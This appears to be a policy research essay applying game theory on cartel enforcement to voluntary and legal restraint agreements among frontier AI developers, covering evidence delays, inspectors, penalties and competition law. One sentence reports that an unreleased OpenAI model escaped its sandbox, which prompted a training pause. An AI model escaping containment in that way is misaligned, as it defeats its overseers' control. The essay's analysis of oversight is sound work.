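Companies' own reports are more direct evidence, but the companies decide what to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

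METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the same question with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's estimates of how much progress had sped up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. The public can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

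Cartels rarely face this difficulty. Lysine producers couldn't learn how to make lysine more cheaply from a rival's sales figures, but detailed evidence about how a developer trains its models may help others train theirs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged a milder version of the problem in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Losses are also hard to compare between developers. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*.

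Even with complete records, people could disagree about which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, found the boundary between capabilities research and other work too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

### How late is the evidence?

Kaplan's article allows a rough estimate because it includes scores for three Claude models that Anthropic had not released. The table compares each with the first released Claude model that scored at least as high on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

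| Unreleased model | Score | First released Claude model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 175.8 | Opus 5.5, September (177.4) | About one month |
| September 2026 | 181.8 | None by early December | More than two months |
| November 2026 | 186.3 | None by early December | Not yet known |

The lag for the August model is longer when measured by pretraining loss, at about three months. The model's loss was 0.238, and the first released model to match that was Fable 5.2, at 0.237. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 around November 10, as Willison (2026) noted at the time.

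The November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points in the five months from June to November, so its best unreleased model was about three and a half months ahead of anything rivals could test.

Reports can come even later. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July 15, almost four months earlier. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in previous years. OpenAI published the figures that show this only in late November, nine months after the change.

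These lags start once a model exists. Training takes weeks or months, so rivals might not learn of a decision to train a model until half a year later. They may hear some news sooner from employees who change jobs.

### Is the evidence sudden, and does it identify the developer?

Most of the evidence consists of separate events, most of which identify the developer. The delays in this table are rough and come from the few cases above.

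| Evidence | How it arrives | Delay | Does it show which developer acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases and benchmark scores | Separate events | One to three months or more | Yes |
| Company reports and outside reviews | Separate events | About four months or more | Yes |
| Chip sales and electricity use | Gradually | Varies | Often not |
| Leaks | Separate events | Unpredictable | Usually |

Restraint among AI developers should be easier to enforce than collusion in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market. If developers had agreed not to build models above some level, the surprise release of such a model would be a bad-news signal with a very high likelihood ratio. Rivals would also know which developer had released it, so they wouldn't have to punish everyone.

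However, a developer decides when to release its models, while a firm in the 2007 paper's market can't decide when its rivals see the price. A developer that trains a forbidden model can use it privately to speed up its own research and postpone the release until rivals can no longer catch up. The release, which is the most informative event, would then come too late to deter the violation.

### Late evidence and the older danger

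The 2007 mechanism requires both fast actions and fast information. The slower of the two determines the outcome, so developers who learn about each other's conduct every three months are in much the same position as firms that set output four times a year. False alarms still reduce the gains from cooperation, but they don't become frequent enough to eliminate those gains.

The bigger danger is that a developer may profit from cheating for too long before its rivals respond, even when the evidence is perfectly accurate. Under perfect monitoring, an agreement holds if rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g), where r is the annual discount rate, t is the number of years rivals need to respond, π is the yearly value of restraint to each developer, and g is the additional yearly gain from cheating. If π is 1 and g is 4, rt can be at most ln 1.25, or about 0.223. The agreement then holds with a delay of up to about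 2.2 years at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, five months at 50 percent, and six weeks at 200 percent.

No company would use a discount rate of 200 percent for ordinary investments, but r also includes the chance that the agreement ends for some other reason, such as a new law or a new competitor that refuses to join. If developers expect a 10 percent chance of this every month, r rises by about 1.3. With an ordinary discount rate of 10 percent, the tolerable delay then falls from more than two years to about two months, within the range of the release lags above.

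The response time t includes both the delay before a developer learns of cheating and the time it then needs to restart its own work and catch up. If the news takes three months and catching up takes another three, an agreement that can survive a delay of only five months fails. Long training runs can therefore make restraint harder to enforce, whereas slow actions helped the firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model collude by giving them more evidence for each decision.

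### Models with hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh's model closely resembles this situation. Two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from zero to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' maximum. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

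Suppose that profits grow by 40 percent a year if both firms race, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 20 percent a year without any risk. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, it is therefore worse for both firms when that risk exceeds 20 percent a year. Each firm may still gain by racing if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, firms whose strategies depend only on current capabilities and safety can't sustain restraint. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and when the risk is high, only restraint is.

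Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm deploys its progress after a fixed lag, and that until then the progress is hidden, earns no money and creates no risk. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so restraint becomes harder to sustain. In Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's partnership, delay made cooperation easier to sustain, because the partners had noisy evidence and gained by pooling it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see each other's progress late but exactly, so they have no noise to average out.

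*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed between two countries. Each country can advance in secret, and monitoring costs money. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. The agreement can last 18.9 months, because once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter a secret program costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but would fail from the start if it cost twice as much. The example shows that an agreement can become unenforceable even though its terms and the quality of monitoring stay the same. It is an illustrative scenario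 with assumed payoffs, so it doesn't predict how long a real pause would last.

### What if a lead ends the game?

A repeated game has the same payoffs every period. A firm that overproduces today earns extra profit but doesn't change tomorrow's market. A developer that cheats for three months, however, keeps the better model and can use it to build the next one.

If such a lead became permanent, later punishment would come too late. Let p be the chance that cheating gives a developer a permanent lead before its rivals respond, and D what that lead is worth a year. The condition for cooperation becomes

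(π + g)(1 − e^(−rt)) + pDe^(−rt) ≤ π.

Suppose again that π is 1 and g is 4, with a discount rate of 50 percent and a response after three months. Without permanent leads, the left side is 0.59 and the agreement holds. If a permanent lead is worth 10 a year, a 5 percent chance of getting one raises the left side to 1.03, which makes cheating profitable.

Recent evidence makes such leads a serious possibility. The most important evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer with a better model also improves faster, so a small lead can widen by itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research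 right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

One objection is that many new training methods work well only at large scale, so progress in small experiments may overstate the gains in full-sized models. Davidson (2026) accepts this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but expects the effect to be small because of how companies probably measure their progress.

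Acceleration would also make the same delay in the evidence hide more progress. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to advance from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A three-month delay would therefore hide only a small part of the progress early on, but about half of it at the end.

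### The case that leads are short

So far, rivals have usually caught up quickly. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 points of each other, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, three points below Fable 5.2. That gap is about a month and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, although Anthropic tested its own models under more favorable settings.

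If leads disappear that fast, cheating brings only a temporary gain, as in an ordinary cartel. But these comparisons cover released models, so they are weak evidence of how far ahead a developer's secret models might be. Rivals also catch up partly by learning from each other. In Gan's scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, though this figure is based on modeling assumptions, not direct measurement. A developer that cheated in secret would presumably share less, so its lead could last longer than past leads have.

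### Do developers want to cheat?

The calculations above assume that each developer gains by cheating while the others comply. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for governments racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the danger of losing control is so great that each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In that case g is negative, and verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect. Fudenberg and Koh's result for high risk supports this view. But developers may disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks the risk is small would still be tempted to race, and its rivals can't observe what it believes.

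Earlier models of AI races treat detection more simply. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams choose in every round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. With some probability, outsiders find out about an unsafe team and refuse to use its product, so it earns nothing. Safe teams never come under suspicion. These models therefore include missed cheating but not the false alarms that the 2007 theorem depends on.

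Experiments suggest that false alarms could matter in a race too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players race for a prize of 100. A safe choice moves a player one step forward, and an unsafe one moves it a step and a half. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. If developers behave the same way, one that wrongly concludes from a noisy benchmark that it has fallen behind may start to race even though nobody has cheated. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and has language models play it.

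## What would make restraint among AI developers enforceable?

AI developers have so far made mostly separate promises. Some depend on what rivals do, and these most closely resemble the conditional strategies in the theory.

### What have developers promised?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models' abilities far outpaced its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge, partly because one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

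Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, argues similarly that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The policy now contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

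| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
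| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and costs no more than the competitor paid | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if one careless competitor is close behind. In such cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't commit to it.

In Green and Porter's model, firms hold back by default and stop when they see evidence of cheating. In the second situation, Anthropic has to hold back only once it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so it doesn't have to if evidence about any of them is missing. Suppose it has four competitors, all of them careful, and an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, it gets strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time.

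OpenAI's clause is closer to Green and Porter's scheme. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A dangerous model that a rival used only internally wouldn't trigger the clause, because it wouldn't have been released. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing this version of the framework.

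Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed the same concern as Anthropic's, according to Semafor: no company can slow down alone without regulation.

Six companies made a more general promise in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

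### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

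Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of what these measures would achieve.

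| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI reaches the same two milestones about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates for the waits assume that developers keep observing them throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Using the same group's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

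The six-week delay has little effect because the rest of the research continues. A 14-day wait does more, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

OpenAI had also slowed down in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence that the company's next model might cross its critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

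Delays like these are unilateral choices, not enforced agreements. Anthropic required nothing of its rivals when it delayed, so a rival that raced through those six weeks broke no promise and lost nothing. In the theory's terms, each company did what it thought best given what the others were doing, and a company acting this way will show restraint only as long as it thinks restraint is best.

Amodei argues that good practices spread because people who choose Anthropic for its safety practices tell the companies they turned down. This rewards restraint, but only when applicants can see it. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) doubted that companies would slow down by themselves, writing that each is under intense pressure not to and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't yet exist.

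### Fixed dates

Developers could make restraint easier to enforce by agreeing to start large pretraining runs only on the first day of each quarter. Any large run that began in February would then be a clear violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to argue about whether it was too fast.

An inspector with access to a developer's records could notice a large training run within days, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Someone outside the data center could perhaps tell from its electricity use that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training a model or serving customers. Even the inspector might miss a run on rented chips at a site the developer hadn't declared.

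Fixed dates can delay punishment for too long. If rivals find out about a violation in January but may not start their own runs until April, the violator gains three months. In the previous section's example, an agreement with a 10 percent chance of ending each month could tolerate a delay of only about two months. An agreement with fixed dates would therefore have to let rivals start as soon as an inspector confirmed a violation.

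Fixed dates for pretraining also leave developers free to make progress by other means, which is why Anthropic's six-week delay gains only days. Fixed dates would do more if they set when a developer may first use a new model for its own research, as Amodei's waiting period does. An inspector could check compliance against records of who used the model and when, though it would still be hard to say which uses count as capabilities research.

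Developers also have a reason to promise to wait while keeping the ability to move early, just as firms that choose their period length in secret all choose the shortest. A promise to wait 60 days does little to restrain a developer if the model is already running on the research team's computers and nobody checks. The inspector therefore has to verify that the team can't use the model, not just take its word that it hasn't.

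### Reports at set intervals

Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each one describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that Anthropic starts using internally just after that date could stay out of the regular reports for about seven months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but the company makes that determination itself.

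An independent inspector could publish its findings on a schedule that no developer controls. The theory gives a reason not to judge too often. Suppose developers promise to use no more than 20 percent of their computing power for capabilities research, and the inspector's monthly estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A cheat uses 30 percent, and the inspector raises the alarm at 25. A developer using 20 percent would then face a false alarm in 16 percent of months, or about twice a year. If the inspector instead judged the average of three monthly estimates with independent errors, the chance would fall to 4 percent per quarter, or about one false alarm every six years, and the inspector would also miss fewer cheats.

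The drawback is that a developer that breaks the agreement could gain a head start of up to three months. In the previous section's example, this is acceptable at a discount rate of 50 percent, where the agreement can survive a five-month delay, but not where it can survive only two months. The body could address this by averaging its estimates to judge small overruns and reporting flagrant ones immediately.

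How long an inspection takes also matters. METR's study of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up took 11 weeks. Inspectors can count the chips assigned to a project much faster than they can measure how quickly research is advancing, which favors rules about inputs.

Lifland prefers a cap on computing power for AI research to Amodei's proposal to block models that cross a capability threshold without better safety measures. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment of risk. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds, but left open where they should lie and how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The vaguer the rule, the more often an honest developer will appear to break it. But a developer can comply fully with a cap on computing power and still advance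 quickly by finding better methods.

### Evidence that names the developer

If developers can punish a violation only by racing, the punishment endangers everyone, including people who had no part in the agreement. This is worse than a price war, which at least gives customers cheaper goods. The earlier formula for losses from false alarms includes only the players' own losses, so it understates the harm from a race started by a false alarm.

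The threat to resume racing if someone cheats may not be credible either. In Green and Porter's model, each firm wants to produce more once the others do, so the threat of a price war is credible. Developers who think a race could end in disaster would be tempted to forgive the violator. If racing is so dangerous that each developer would hold back whatever the others did, the threat is not credible, but it is also not needed. Enforcement is hardest when the risk is moderate, so that a developer gains by cheating and its rivals lose by punishing it.

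Evidence that identifies the violator allows a milder penalty. A developer that gets three months ahead of an agreed schedule could have to pause while the others continue at the agreed pace. If inspectors catch 60 percent of such violations, and a month's pause hurts a developer as much as a month's lead helps it, the pause has to last five months to remove the incentive to get ahead. A mistaken accusation would shift an advantage from one developer to the others without requiring anyone to race.

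This penalty also has a limit. A violator will accept the pause only if it would rather do so than see the agreement collapse.

To get such evidence, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each frontier company host outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

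Each team of evaluators works inside one company, so it is clear which developer its findings concern. The team can examine training in progress, while outsiders have to wait for a release. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious conduct, which would give evaluators more to examine. They could still miss work that employees kept off the recorded systems, and they might hesitate to accuse a company that can end their access. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from serving as an outside reviewer of its risk reports, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the choice of reviewers.

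### Prompt disclosure of serious violations

An agreement can combine regular reports with a requirement that evaluators or employees disclose a serious violation as soon as they find it. Such a disclosure is a bad-news signal, like the accidents in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's partnership model, and remains useful however quickly developers can act.

Enforcing restraint requires violations to come to light soon, as well as a high likelihood ratio. Suppose restraint is worth 1 a year to each developer, cheating brings another 4 a year, and the discount rate is 50 percent. If an unfounded disclosure happens once in 20 years and any disclosure ends the agreement, cheating is unprofitable if violations surface within about five months on average. A violation that stays secret for two years is too profitable to deter, even if there are no unfounded disclosures.

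Under current rules, rivals might not learn of every breach. Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly tell its board, but telling the public is optional. A rival could therefore remain unaware of a breach that Anthropic had confirmed. Amodei wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents attributed to their new models. That would cover a model that attacks someone's network, but not necessarily a company that trains a model too early, if the model behaves well.

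The more severely an agreement punishes disclosed violations, the more reason a developer has to hide them. Suppose a hidden violation has a one in four chance of being discovered. A developer will disclose it only if the penalty for concealment is at least four times the penalty for a violation it discloses.

### What can courts do that rivals can't?

Rivals can threaten to take away only what the agreement is worth. A legal penalty can be larger.

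With the same payoffs, a developer that cheats for three months before an inspection gains 1. If the inspection catches 60 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 1 percent of honest developers, the penalty must be at least 1/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 1.7. With quarterly inspections and a discount rate of 50 percent, the agreement's future is worth about 1.85, so the threat of ending it is just enough to deter cheating. At 140 percent, roughly the rate that applies if the agreement has a 10 percent chance of ending each month, its future is worth only 0.7, which is too little. A fine of 1.7 would work in both cases, provided the developer still has to pay it after the agreement has ended.

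Wrongful fines would cost each honest developer about 0.07 a year, or 7 percent of what restraint is worth to it. The public would receive that money, whereas no one recovers the value that a needless race destroys. A court can also hear a developer's explanation before punishing it, which should reduce mistakes.

Larger penalties make slower detection tolerable. With a fine of 10, violations could take about two years to surface on average, compared with five months under private retaliation. But no company can pay more than it owns, so legal penalties have a limit too. A fine also comes too late if the violator has already gained an irreversible lead.

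In that case, prevention is better, because a developer that needs permission before training a model can't profit from the training while a court considers the evidence. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block dangerous releases, as well as internal training and use, under a defined procedure. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over such decisions because the science of assessing risk is still weak.

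Ordinary liability for damage does less to enforce restraint. A developer that breaks an agreement without hurting anyone would owe no damages, and one that causes a catastrophe may owe far more than it can pay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety and wants regulation as well, and Mowshowitz agrees.

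### Competition law

An agreement among competing AI developers to delay new models restricts what they sell, which competition law exists to prevent. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The tools that would enforce restraint are the same ones cartels used: common limits, reports on each member, and compensation from members who exceed their share. An authority looking only at these arrangements couldn't tell whether the developers were making AI safer or keeping it expensive. Even a well-meaning developer, if it is ahead, has a commercial reason to favor rules that freeze everyone's position.

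Developers can avoid an explicit agreement by each publishing its own conditions, as Anthropic does, but they then have no common inspector and no way to collect a penalty. A government could instead impose the limits itself or authorize a specific agreement. It could also have the inspecting body publish only whether each developer complied, keeping prices, customers and research methods confidential. This would make it harder for developers to coordinate on prices through the reports, and would protect trade secrets that detailed reports could expose.

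### Can only states enforce restraint?

Private enforcement may be enough for modest restraint. If each developer gives up little by waiting, inspectors find violations within weeks, and leads over rivals don't last, the threat of losing the agreement can outweigh the gain from cheating. The case for state enforcement gets stronger as developers have to give up more, because the temptation to cheat grows and private penalties don't. Getting every developer to join is also difficult, and a law would bind those that refuse. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all frontier developers to agree on a common approach.

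But a national law doesn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, so an agreement with China will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

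No court can fine the United States or China, so an agreement between them would again depend on retaliation, with its limits. But each government could inspect and penalize the companies on its own territory, and the two could check each other's inspections. Amodei notes that the White House has moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small step towards faster evidence. The two governments could use it to tell each other about incidents within hours, but each would choose which ones to report.
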